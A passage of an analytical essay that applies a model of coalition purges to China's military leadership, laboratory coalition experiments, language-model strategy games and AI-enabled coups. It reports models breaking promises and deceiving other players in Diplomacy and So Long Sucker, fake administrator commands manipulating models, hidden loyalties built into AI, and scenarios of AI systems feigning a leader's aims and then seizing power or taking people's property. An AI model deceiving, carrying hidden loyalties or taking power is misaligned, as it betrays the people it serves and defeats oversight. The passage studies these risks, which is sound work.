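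The Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, had seven members in late 2022, including its chairman, Xi Jinping. Three of them, Li Shangfu, Miao Hua and He Weidong, had lost their seats by the end of 2025. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reports that Zhang Youxia, the second-in-command, and Liu Zhenli lost theirs on 28 August 2026. The Communist Party expelled both men in September. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) gives the official reason as serious violations of discipline and law.

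That left Xi and one general, Zhang Shengmin, who also has a senior role in enforcing discipline within the military. On 29 October the party promoted him to the Politburo, which until then had no members left from the armed forces (Wu 2026, *China elevates a military general to the Politburo*). The purge reached well beyond the commission. Caixin counts 33 people expelled from the party, including 24 full members of its Central Committee, in *五中全会人事调整一览* (2026), a list of personnel changes at the same party meeting.

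If the seven members of the commission had nearly equal power, the commission should have lasted under the purge model. Once one member was removed, the remaining six should have shrunk to three in a single step and then stopped. Instead, the commission shrank from seven members to six, five, four and then two over about three years. Two is the only size that can't last under majority rule, unless both members have exactly the same power.

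The outcome makes more sense if Xi outweighed the other six combined. In that case he needed nobody's consent, and none of the generals could protect themselves by refusing to join a purge. But a ruler that strong could have removed everyone at the start, and the basic model can't explain why he took three years or why he kept Zhang Shengmin. The ordinary reasons for both are that an army needs commanders and that finding replacements takes time. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) notes that acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to fill many senior posts in August. Xi may also have grown stronger with each removal, as the leader does in Svolik's model of power gathered out of sight.

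On balance, the commission looks much more like the staff of a dominant leader than a self-enforcing group of near-equals. Xi may still depend on people outside it, such as senior civilians in the party, but outsiders can't see how much power they have. If the real ruling coalition is larger than the commission, that coalition may have purged the generals.

Specialists also dispute the purely strategic reading, or at least add to it. Mingda Qiu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Wu that the campaign against corruption is permanent and that Xi sees corruption and indiscipline as threats to the party's existence. Some of the officers may simply have been corrupt, but accusing a rival of corruption is also a convenient way to remove him, so the charges alone don't show why an officer was purged.

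The case also suggests that older evidence may be out of date. In Svolik's book, China is a leading example of regular meetings and formal rules helping leaders to share power. That book and Newson and Trebbi's conclusion about China's balanced factions both came before these purges. Both may have been right at the time, since the members of a real coalition can become one man's subordinates by the next decade.

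### What would count as a test

The simplest prediction to test is that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006), an early version of the 2008 paper, suggests this as a consequence of the theory but gives no count of real juntas to support it.

Even if three-person juntas turned out to be common, the number of armed services could explain their size. Argentina's juntas after the coup of 1976 had three members because the country had an army, a navy and an air force. Chile's had four because it also included the national police. It kept four seats from 1973 until 1990, although in the basic model a coalition of four nearly equal members should break up. When Augusto Pinochet dismissed the air force commander in 1978, another air force general took his seat, so the junta stayed the same size.

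A better test would compare how long groups of different sizes last. If members have nearly equal power, groups of three and seven should outlive groups of four, five and six. Researchers would first have to show that the members are nearly equal, because unequal members can form a lasting coalition of any size except two. They would also need to exclude bodies whose size is fixed by law and whose vacancies are filled automatically.

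The model's most distinctive claim is about who loses office, and it is hard to test mainly because power has to be measured before the purge. Afterwards, an observer can easily call the victim strong because his colleagues removed him, or weak because he failed to save himself. A fair test would choose a measure in advance, such as troops commanded, posts controlled or years in office, and use it to predict who, if anyone, would be purged in many groups, including those where nobody was.

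The most informative groups would be ones where the theories make different predictions. One example is the four generals with powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, for whom the purge model and Riker's size principle predict different survivors. Beria's fall is less informative because Gamson's theory predicts it too.

Personal loyalty is another rival explanation. Egorov and Sonin note that competent subordinates are more likely to betray a dictator, so he may prefer loyal ones. Like the purge model, this can explain why able and powerful people lose office. But the purge model gives no special reason to remove a weak official whom the leader distrusts, and the loyalty explanation gives none to remove a powerful friend he still trusts. Many observers considered Zhang Youxia to be Xi's closest ally in the army, and the two men's fathers had fought together. Zhang's fall suggests that this shared past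 gave him little protection, though it doesn't show whether Xi feared his power or had stopped trusting him.

Fear of revolt is easier to distinguish from the purge model. If leaders include ethnic groups because those groups might rebel, cabinets should become narrower when the army grows stronger or the groups lose their weapons. In the purge model, a change outside the coalition should make no difference as long as the balance of power among its members stays the same. The African evidence favours fear of revolt as an explanation of ethnic balance. For struggles inside a small leadership, nobody has yet measured power well enough to say whether the purge model predicts better than a simple rule, such as leaders removing whoever could most easily replace them.

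## What people and language models do in games of alliance and elimination

In an experiment, the researcher assigns each player's power and every player can see it, whereas historians can only estimate how much power each member of a politburo had. Researchers can therefore separate three kinds of behaviour that are easily confused in a real purge: turning on the strongest member, refusing an ally who could strike next, and breaking promises. The players are usually students, but more recently researchers have also had language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, play such games against one another.

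### Turning on the strongest

In 1957 the psychologists W. Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff reported experiments with a three-player board game. *Age- and Sex-Differences in the Formation of Coalitions* (Vinacke and Gullickson, 1963) describes the rules. Each player has a fixed weight and moves forward by that weight times the number the experimenter rolls on a die. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the strongest player wins if nobody forms an alliance. But any two players can beat the third by adding their weights together, once they have agreed how to divide a prize of 100 points. They cannot break the alliance until the next game.

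The weaker players tended to unite against the strongest. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, 93% of male student groups and 63% of female student groups formed a two-person alliance in all three of their games. Only 3 of 20 groups of seven- and eight-year-olds did so. The children more often formed no alliance or agreed that all three would tie.

In an early version of the board game, with weights of 3, 2 and 2, the strongest player joined the winning side about 29% of the time and each of the others more than 85% of the time. Wissink, van Beest and colleagues (2021) report these figures in *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation*, but they doubt much of the older evidence because many studies were small and offered no real money. Another problem is that the strongest player wins the game if nobody forms an alliance, so he may be slow to see that he needs one.

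Wissink and colleagues therefore used a simpler game with cash payments. Three players have 4, 3 and 2 units, and winning a prize takes at least 5, so any two players can win together but nobody can win alone. The prize is the same for every pair. The strongest player was still left out unusually often, both in a laboratory with 52 groups of students and on two online platforms.

The players' first offers suggest why. The strongest players asked for more than the others did, and the weaker players expected this and approached each other. If a pair divides $100 in proportion to its units, the two weaker players get $60 and $40 by allying with each other. Each would get less by pairing with the strongest player, $43 and $33 respectively. Gamson's explanation is that a strong partner takes too large a share. Fear of a later purge cannot explain the result, because nobody in this game can expel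 an ally.

Language models also seem to become wary of a leading player. In the board game Diplomacy, seven European powers negotiate in private and then move their armies at the same time, and nothing enforces their agreements. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models in 20 games each. The tested model always played France, against six copies of a small model called Devstral. After each round of talks, the players rated one another on a scale from enemy to ally.

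Players generally rated another player worse as its army grew. OpenAI's o3 was an exception, staying on good terms with its neighbours despite having a large army. A growing player also came to see the other players as enemies, so they may have been reacting to its aggression as well as its size. Lower ratings also don't show that the other players joined forces against the leader.

Tournaments in which models vote one another out look more like purges. In lechmazur's *Elimination Game Benchmark*, players talk in public and in private and remove one player after another until two remain. The eliminated players then choose the winner. SourcePulse's *elimination_game* puts the number of players at eight. *Agent Island* describes a similar contest in which seven randomly chosen models play under anonymous names, with five rounds of elimination before the final vote.

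These tournaments are a poor test of whether strength is dangerous to the player who has it. Each player has one vote, so nobody starts with more power. If the names are anonymous, the players also can't tell at the start which rival is the most capable model. The first player eliminated may have talked too much or been slow to find allies.

### Refusing an ally who could strike next

People may avoid a strong partner because he is expensive or because they fear him. *Too Big to Prevail* (Ke, Morath and colleagues, 2021) separates the two motives. At Wuhan University, 240 participants played 15 rounds in groups of four. In each group, three players had 4 votes each and the fourth had 7 or 9. A coalition needed more than half of all votes to win a prize of 96 yuan, at a time when a student research assistant earned about 30 yuan an hour. Participants were paid for one round, chosen at random.

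In one version, players agreed on a binding division of the prize when they formed the coalition. In another, they divided it afterwards, and any part of the coalition with more than two-thirds of its votes could take everything. A player with 9 votes could do this to a single partner, because he had 69% of the pair's votes, but a player with 7 votes had only 64% and couldn't. The three weaker players were safe in a coalition together, because any two of them had exactly two-thirds of the votes and needed more.

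The table shows how often the strongest player was in the winning coalition.

| Strongest player's votes | Binding division | Division decided afterwards | Decided afterwards, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 86% | 93% | 91% |
| 9 | 95% | 49% | 40% |

The two extra votes cut the strongest player's chance of being in the winning coalition by almost half when the division wasn't binding, but did him no harm when it was. This is good evidence that people look one step ahead and avoid a partner who could take everything.

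When the strongest player had 9 votes and the prize was divided only after a coalition had formed, 37% of the winning coalitions still consisted of him and one weaker player. Joining him was not always a losing choice, because he offered his partner something in 57% of these pairs. The weaker partner received 26% of the prize on average, compared with 33% in a coalition of the three weaker players.

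An experiment at the University of Hawaii followed the 2008 model of Acemoglu and colleagues even more closely. In 2014 and 2015, 132 undergraduates played the model's game of proposals and votes in groups of three, with powers of 20, 35 and 45. The survivors split a prize, usually $5, in proportion to their power, and eliminated players got nothing. If two players survived, the stronger could then remove the weaker. As with rulers A, B and C, the model predicts that all three will stay.

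Only about 30% of the early paid games and 40% of the later ones ended with all three players still in. In the first few games, at least half the groups ended with one person taking everything, which is closer to Tullock's prediction than to the model's.

The main reason was that the weakest player accepted about 40% of offers to pair with a stronger player. In a pair with the middle player, the weakest would get $1.82 if the pair lasted, compared with $1 if all three players stayed, so joining was worthwhile only if the chance of surviving was above 55%. When the middle player had proposed the pair, the weakest survived only 30% of the time.

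The weakest players learned to propose keeping everyone, which made up 41% of their opening proposals in the early games and 76% in the later ones. The weakest player proposed a pair with the middle player in 34% of cases and with the strongest in only 6%.

The middle player kept proposing a pair with the weakest player about 73% of the time, in both early and late games. Enough of the weakest players accepted that proposing the pair earned the middle player $2.84 on average, compared with $1.80 for proposing to keep everyone. So the model's prediction can fail even when most people look ahead, because the minority who don't look ahead give others a reason to propose the pair.

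Larger sums may make people more careful. When the last game was for $50, roughly two-thirds of the groups kept all three players, compared with about 40% when it was for $5 or $20. But only 18 groups played for $50. In a simple comparison between sessions, the difference could easily be due to chance, although a regression using all the games found an effect.

The tournaments between language models provide little evidence about this kind of refusal, because their rules force players to continue. In the purge model, eight members with exactly equal votes would all be safe, but in the Elimination Game, eight players must keep removing one another until two remain, so we can't see whether they would have stopped. The eliminated players also choose the winner, so they keep some power, unlike victims in the basic purge model, and the survivors have a reason to treat them well.

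*So Long Sucker*, a four-player game that the mathematician John Nash and three colleagues designed in 1950, has a similar limitation. Players place coloured chips on piles and capture piles by matching colours, and a player who runs out has to ask the others for help. Nobody can win without eventually betraying an ally. A post also titled *So Long Sucker* (2026) describes 162 games between Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B.

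| Length of game | GPT-OSS 120B won | Gemini 3 Flash won |
|---|---|---|
| About 17 turns | 67% | 9% |
| About 54 turns | 10% | 90% |

Gemini may have planned further ahead than its rivals, which would matter more in a long game. But a reader commented on *So Long Sucker* that the long games were barely competitive, with results of 90%, 10%, 0% and 0%. Gemini may have won them mainly by exploiting weak opponents, as the middle player did in Hawaii.

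### Keeping promises

In one version of the Wuhan experiment, players could send messages before forming a coalition, and many used them to say how they would divide the prize. Ke and colleagues compared these messages with the divisions the players later proposed. The strongest players broke their word in 59% of cases and the weaker players in 12%.

Power explains much of the difference. When the strongest player had 9 votes, he said on average that he would take 49% of the prize and then asked for 70%. The weaker players, who could do little against him, broke only 3% of their promises. When he had 7 votes and needed his partner's consent, the weaker players had some leverage and broke 24% of their promises. Messages didn't help the player with 9 votes find allies. He joined the winning coalition 40% of the time with messages and 49% of the time without them, a difference that could be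 due to chance.

Talking can still affect which groups form. In a laboratory study of lasting coalitions, Baron, Bowen and Nunnari found that coalitions were more common and lasted longer when members could communicate. Private messages led to more bare-majority coalitions and fewer that included everyone. Private messages may therefore help people agree on whom to exclude, even if they don't make promises more believable.

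How leaders reward supporters also depends on how many they need. In *Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory* (Bausch, 2017), leaders divided winnings within their group and then stood for reselection. Those who needed a large coalition relied heavily on benefits that everyone shared, while those who needed a small one were more likely to pay chosen individuals. Selectorate theory predicts this pattern, but the result doesn't show whether leaders would keep promises to supporters they no longer needed.

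Language models broke a large share of their promises in Diplomacy. Duffy and colleagues followed four models through eight games each and compared each model's promises with its next orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises, 35%, and Kimi K2 broke the largest, 51%. The rate depended heavily on what the model had promised.

| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To attack together | To support an ally's units |
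|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |
| Mistral Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models kept promises that demanded little of them and broke those that restricted them most. They may be right, but incompetence would produce a similar pattern. A model can keep a promise not to attack by doing nothing, but to support an ally it must write a correct order. The game software rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and these often included support orders. Duffy and colleagues also counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so some of these "betrayals" may have been mistakes.

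Other evidence shows more clearly that models can deceive on purpose, but doesn't show how often they do. *A Game of Bots* quotes a message from the Elimination Game in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet misleads another player about a secret alliance to influence a vote. The message came from a search for the most frightening lines in the logs, so it isn't typical. In *So Long Sucker*, Gemini set up fake institutions, such as an "alliance bank", to make taking its allies' chips look legitimate.

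These tricks worked much less well on people. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* reports that 605 people later played against the models and won 88.4% of the time. A player with no advantage would win about 25% of four-player games. The same account puts the original study at 146 games and Gemini's win rate in the complex ones at 70%, but the earlier post gives 162 games and 90%. The exact win rates are therefore uncertain, though people clearly did far better than the models.

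### How far the results carry over

The stakes in these experiments are tiny compared with those in politics. Beria was killed after misjudging his allies, but a student in Hawaii who made the same mistake usually lost about a dollar. More danger might make people think harder about the next purge, as players in the $50 games seemed to, but it might also make them strike first. Most of the players were anonymous students who met in new groups for each game, so they had little chance to build a reputation or take revenge, whereas rulers may have known one another for decades.

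Instructions can change how language models play. Duffy and colleagues rewrote their prompt to demand aggressive play and told the models that holding a position never wins. Mistral Small then ordered its units to stay put 24% of the time, down from 59%, and Devstral won nine games in ten as France, up from three. When a model attacks its neighbours under such a prompt, it may only be following instructions.

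Models can also be manipulated in ways that would not work on a general. In another test, Turkey had one round of talks to win over the other powers, all of which regarded it as an enemy. Fake administrator commands reduced their hostility in 31% of attempts, compared with 11% for ordinary lies. Mistral Small played all of the targets, so other models might have been harder to fool.

Language models' training data probably includes strategy guides to Diplomacy and discussions of Nash's game, and may include accounts of the purge model. A language model that refuses a dangerous ally might therefore be reasoning about the next purge or repeating a known answer. Results also date quickly. Much stronger models have replaced those that played in 2025 and early 2026, and the newer ones may plan further ahead, lie more skilfully or make fewer mistakes in carrying out their promises.

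### A test with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10

The Hawaii experiment tests the purge model directly, but only in its simplest form. When there are three players and none can win alone, the model always predicts that everyone stays, and the weakest player needs to foresee only one further removal. In the Wuhan experiment, people left out a dangerous partner, but the game ended once they divided the prize. None of these experiments tests whether people remove the strongest member and then stop because they see that another purge would endanger them.

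Four players with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10 could provide such a test. If the survivors shared the prize in proportion to power, both the purge model and Gamson's theory would predict the strongest player's removal. An equal split would be better, because the strongest player would then get no more than any other survivor, while the purge model would still predict that player's removal. With a prize of $120, each survivor would get $30 in a group of four, $40 in a group of three and $60 in a pair.

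The players would make proposals and vote by majority of power, as in the 2008 model. Half of the groups would play a version in which the first purge ends the game. The others could keep purging until they chose to stop or no proposal passed. If people avoid the strongest player, comparing the two versions would show why.

| How players think | If the first purge ends the game | If purges can continue |
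|---|---|---|
| They look only at the next payoff | The strongest and one ally share the prize | The strongest takes an ally, then removes him |
| They look ahead to later purges | The strongest and one ally share the prize | 3, 4 and 5 remove the strongest, then stop |
| They dislike the strongest but don't look ahead | 3, 4 and 5 remove the strongest | 3, 4 and 5 remove the strongest, then turn on one another |

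The researchers could also ask players before each vote to guess who would be left at the end, and pay them for correct guesses. This would help distinguish players who keep a colleague because they think it is fair from those who keep him for protection. If the strongest player lost his place in a third of the groups in one version and two-thirds in the other, about 30 independent groups per version would usually be enough to detect the difference. The players should have some practice first, since the students in Hawaii needed several games to learn. A second round of the experiment could add private messages to see whether the strongest player can persuade the others to let him back in.

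Researchers could have language models play the same game many more times at little cost. They could change the story and give the players powers of 31, 42, 53 and 104, which would make it harder for the models to rely on memory. The three weaker players would still need one another to defeat the strongest, and would still be safe with one another afterwards. A model that looks ahead should make the same choices as in the original game, but one that has only memorised the published examples might not.

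## What advanced AI changes for the groups that control it

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them may refuse an order. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need and let a handful of people, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They have in mind AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, cyberattack and political strategy, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. They describe three dangers:

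- Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them.
- Someone could give AI systems a hidden loyalty, so that they appear to serve an institution while working for one person.
- A few executives or officials could keep the strongest systems for themselves.

A leader may want obedient AI for ordinary reasons, long before thinking of a coup. Managers at an AI company may reject extra ethical limits because those limits would slow the work down. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief can reasonably argue that robots should follow his orders, and the threat of war gives everyone a reason to hurry.

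Forethought thinks hidden loyalties in AI systems are most likely to come from the leaders of AI companies. Once AI does most of the work of building AI, an executive could have each generation of systems build the same loyalty into the next, and few people would be in a position to notice. Access to advanced AI could also narrow without any plot. Rising costs may leave only one or two leading projects, and safety rules may keep the most dangerous abilities from ordinary employees but not from their bosses.

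### What AI does to the balance of power

If AI makes every member of a coalition a hundred times stronger, the outcome in the purge model stays the same. If rulers A, B and C start with power 3, 4 and 5, they end up with 300, 400 and 500, and C still has less power than A and B combined.

Giving every member the same AI system can change who is purged, because it adds the same amount to each member's power instead of multiplying it. Among the generals with powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the weakest loses his place. Suppose each of them gets an AI system worth 2 units, which brings them to 4, 6, 9 and 12. The three weaker generals can now trust one another, because the one with 9 units can't overpower the other two, who have 10 together. The three hold 19 of the 31 units, so they remove the strongest general, and the weakest keeps his place.

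Exclusive access has the opposite effect. If C's power rises from 5 to more than 7 while A and B stay the same, C can remove them both. Suppose instead that C's power doubles every six months and the others' power doubles every year. C then outweighs A and B combined after about six months, so a yearly review of their agreement would come too late.

A and B might foresee this and still fail to prevent it. Together they are strong enough to remove C at the start, but B would then remove A. A loses everything either way and keeps its income longer by waiting, so it has no reason to help. The ruling party with three factions solved a similar problem by replacing each leader before his faction grew too strong. That worked because a faction grew only while it held the leadership. If C's growth comes from its own computers, taking away C's title won't stop that growth.

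Replacing staff with machines shifts power within the coalition. Suppose a leader has 6 units of power, an army chief has 4 and a police chief has 3. All three are safe, because the two chiefs together outweigh the leader. Now robots that obey the leader replace some of the soldiers. The power that the army chief loses goes to the leader, who can rule alone once robots have replaced just over an eighth of the army. The police chief falls too, even though none of his officers have been replaced.

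The leader may not even need to interfere with the army. Suppose he has 8 units on paper but can use only 6, because a quarter of his guards would refuse to arrest a colleague. If machines replace his guards, he can use all 8 and outweighs the two chiefs. Guards who might refuse an order are in effect members of the coalition.

Hidden loyalties undermine the assumption that everyone knows how strong everyone else is. The generals with powers of 3, 4 and 5 should be able to remove a colleague who has 10. But if slightly more than 1 of their 12 units of power is secretly loyal to him, he has more than 11 and they have less than 11. They would attack, expecting to win, and lose everything. Even an honest general can't easily prove that he has no hidden supporters.

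These calculations may understate the danger because they assume a coup must overpower everyone else. Forethought points out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. A group with exclusive access to strong AI might prevent intervention by hacking military communications and convincing officers that the coup had already succeeded.

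### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar also thinks that power could become concentrated without anyone seizing it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, she describes a future in which AI makes most voters richer and they elect whoever offers them the most. Those elections no longer settle much, because a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe.

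In the purge model, this resembles the gradual decline of A, who stays in the coalition until A's power falls below 1. A's share of the income falls from 25% to 10% before that point, then drops to nothing. If voters' power works like A's, they could lose influence for years with no sign of danger except a shrinking share, and even that sign would be hidden if the economy grew fast enough to make them richer.

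AI could also weaken the threat from outside the coalition. Francois and colleagues explained Africa's broad cabinets partly by leaders' fear of revolt, and a ruler with an AI police force would have less to fear. He might also depend less on taxing the public. Forethought compares AI to oil, since a government that can fund itself by taxing AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens prosperous.

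The comparison with the purge model works less well for the oligarchs themselves. As long as courts enforce their contracts, they can make binding promises to one another, which A, B and C can't, so mutual fear isn't what holds them together. The model would apply only if they became stronger than the courts.

In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar writes that some researchers worry most about deliberate power grabs, while others worry most about economic forces that favour a few people who may not be seeking power at all. Those who fear power grabs disagree about whether a company's chief executive or a head of state is the greater threat. The distinction between power grabs and economic forces matters here because the purge model is much more useful for analysing struggles among rivals than slow economic change.

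### OpenAI's staff and its board

In November 2023, four of the six board members who controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who was also on the board. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

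Four votes out of six were formally enough. But the directors controlled a company that would have been worth little without its staff, and the staff could leave together. Counting board votes would therefore have predicted the wrong outcome. Boix and Svolik see this weakness in councils whose members lack power of their own.

The episode is weaker evidence for the purge model's account of who survives. Altman could return after his dismissal, and nobody faced a second purge of the kind A fears from B. The employees also had several possible motives for signing. Many liked Altman or expected to profit from a planned sale of their shares, and some may have signed because most of their colleagues already had.

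It also shows that powerful employees don't always restrain a leader. The staff used their power to defeat the board, whose job was to oversee Altman.

The same threat would be much weaker at a company where AI did the research. Forethought expects that automation could eventually leave only senior leaders with access to the best systems. The winner of such a dispute would then depend on whom the systems obey. Four directors could dismiss a chief executive and the work would go on without him, provided the systems followed the company's rules. If they obeyed the chief executive instead, the directors' votes would matter even less than they did in 2023.

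### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A 2026 dispute raised the question of how much power a developer keeps after supplying an AI system. Anthropic's contracts barred the US Department of War (the Pentagon) from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February, Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March he declared its products a supply chain risk. The department then ordered them removed from its systems within 180 days.

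According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a department memorandum cited Anthropic's ability to change Claude's guardrails and its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The memorandum also mentioned an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. An under secretary wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote off switch.

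On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". It saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that they didn't matter under the law in question. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model could shut down during a military operation.

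Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deliberate subversion by deceptive means, but not a supplier that openly enforced the terms of its contract, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in the case.

The legal position is still unsettled. In August, a judge in California struck down a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record behind the government's actions "slim". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department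 of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

In terms of the purge model, a developer that shapes each new version of a system holds part of the power that the system gives its users. Whether this is a danger or a safeguard depends on whom one trusts. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier may criticise the government or refuse its business, but creates too much uncertainty if it has control over lawful military uses. The fear of hidden loyalties partly supports this argument, since a dishonest developer could use the same control to make an army's systems secretly serve it, though nobody showed that Anthropic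 had done this.

Forethought recommends contract terms that limit what governments can do with AI, partly because a government can't change such terms alone. The dispute shows a weakness in that reasoning, since a veto protects little if the person it restrains can replace whoever holds it. The department couldn't rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could exclude Anthropic and look for a supplier with fewer conditions.

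Other companies had reason to wonder whether they would be next. Henderson warned that any replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. This fear can lead companies to give in or to defend the first target. Technology trade associations and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs in Anthropic's defence, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, though some of them may have acted on principle rather than out of fear.

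### Would AI systems spare people for fear of being next?

Advanced AI systems might become members of the ruling coalition with aims of their own, as well as tools that give their owners power. A leader who purged all his human allies would then still have to worry about the AI systems. Forethought mentions a scenario in which AI systems pretend to share a leader's aims, help him seize power, and later take it from him.

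Some writers hope that such systems would spare people for the same reason that A, B and C spare one another. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people should rely on law more than on shared values for protection from robots. Guive Assadi similarly argues in *The case for AI property rights* that if AI systems can earn wages and own property, they will not want to steal from people, because any AI system could be the next victim.

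His main example is Alaska, where property is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 US states could amend the constitution and take it all. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone would fear for their own property, and people would stop working and investing. He also points to Soviet Russia after 1917, where the government seized land and factories, and industrial output fell by about 80%.

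In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan objects that useful AI systems could seize people's property because people produce nothing, while leaving one another's alone. Assadi replies that systems that are useful now will later become obsolete. If there are weak, medium and strong AI systems, the weak ones can see that they will eventually be in the same position as people, with savings but nothing to sell. They therefore have reason to oppose a rule that those who produce nothing lose everything.

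A simple calculation shows what this argument needs. Suppose people own a tenth of all wealth and AI systems own the rest. If the AI systems divide people's property in proportion to their own, each becomes about 11% richer. At β = 0.9, a secure income of 1 a year is worth 10 today. Suppose that after the seizure, each system has a chance d of losing everything in each later year. Its new income is then worth

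1.11/(1 − 0.9(1 − d))

This is less than 10 if d is above about 1.2%. So even a small fear of being next would protect people who own a tenth of the wealth. If they owned half, the fear would have to be about 11% a year, because there would be more to gain by robbing them.

But d is only the extra danger that the seizure creates. If AI systems would lose their property when they became obsolete anyway, sparing people would not protect them. The seizure also creates no extra danger for them if they expect to stay useful through upgrades, or if they can all agree on a line between AI and people. *On owning galaxies* raises one such objection, arguing that AI systems might respect one another's property without including people in the agreement. They might not even have to break the law, since AI systems far more intelligent than people could persuade them to sign their property away in trades.

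In the United States before the Civil War, white citizens had fairly secure property for generations while the law treated enslaved people as property, and most of them apparently didn't conclude that they would be next. Assadi replies that most possible divisions of society never lead to war, and that people and AI systems may end up in mixed groups with no clear line between them. He thinks denying AI systems any rights would make the line sharper. But he accepts that his argument fails if a single system becomes stronger than everyone else, or if AI systems can coordinate almost perfectly.

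The purge model supports the sceptics here. If three AI systems have powers of 3, 4 and 5 and all people together have 0.1, people are like the weak newcomer whom A, B and C could purge without endangering themselves. The systems learn nothing from the purge that they couldn't have worked out beforehand, so it gives them no new reason to be afraid. If people's combined power were between 1 and 5, they would be safe, because the systems with powers of 3 and 4 would keep them and remove the strongest system instead.

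In the model, fear of being next protects only those whose removal would unsettle the rest. Assadi's argument adds a second kind of protection, based on precedent instead of power. This could matter when AI systems are unsure who will be excluded next, which the basic model doesn't consider. But his example of Alaska is weak evidence for it, because courts protect Alaskans, and this section concerns a situation where courts no longer have any power over the strongest.

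*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, models people and AI systems under today's law as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither attacked. If AI systems could own property and make contracts, the two sides could trade repeatedly, and each would have future gains to lose by attacking.

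This gives AI systems a direct reason to keep people around that doesn't depend on precedent. That reason lasts only as long as people have something to sell, whereas Assadi's argument is meant to apply even when human labour is worthless. Both arguments have a problem if one side can destroy the other completely, because nobody would be left to punish it by refusing to trade.

### What different remedies would change

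Forethought recommends sharing strong AI systems among several groups rather than leaving them to one. In the example of the generals with powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, giving everyone the same system saved the weakest, but the strongest lost his place, so he would have good reason to oppose sharing. It may be easier to agree on a sharing rule before anyone knows who will be ahead.

Buying military AI from several independent suppliers limits how much power anyone can gain through a hidden loyalty in one supplier's systems. If three suppliers each provide a third of the systems, a dishonest one controls only that third. The protection is weaker if all three used the same AI to design their products, because the products might share flaws. A third of an army could also be enough for a coup if the rest didn't resist.

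#### Several keys

Another idea is to require several people to approve a dangerous order, which 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends for extreme actions by military AI. How well this works depends as much on who appoints the officials as on how many there are. Suppose each of three officials has a 20% chance of approving an illegal order. If they decide independently, all three will approve it less than 1% of the time. If the ruler chose all three for their loyalty, the chance could be close to 100%.

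The officials' safety also depends on whether they can take away one another's keys. If a majority can, and every key counts equally, the officials are like a committee with exactly equal votes, where a group of four is safe but a group of three is not. Requiring everyone's approval would also protect three officials, but any one of them could then block a legitimate order.

#### AI that obeys the law

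If AI systems refused illegal orders, they could provide some of the restraint on rulers that soldiers and officials provide now. They might even act as the judge that A, B and C lack, unless two of the rulers could retrain the AI as easily as they could dismiss a human judge. But in a constitutional crisis, the authorities may disagree about what the law is, and a ruler with enough support can change the law before giving the order.

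AI that enforces promises could also make a purge easier. Suppose A and B jointly build what Assadi calls a treaty bot, an AI system that enforces an agreement between the parties who designed it. If the system can reliably stop B from attacking A, then A and B can remove C and share C's income.

An AI system therefore protects the whole coalition only if its rules cover everyone in it. A private pact between two members makes the coalition as a whole less safe. Such a pact may be hard to make because, as Assadi notes, one party could hide a weakness in the system that the less skilled party might be unable to find. Better methods for checking AI systems would help detect hidden loyalties, but they would also make private pacts more reliable.

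#### Vetoes from outside

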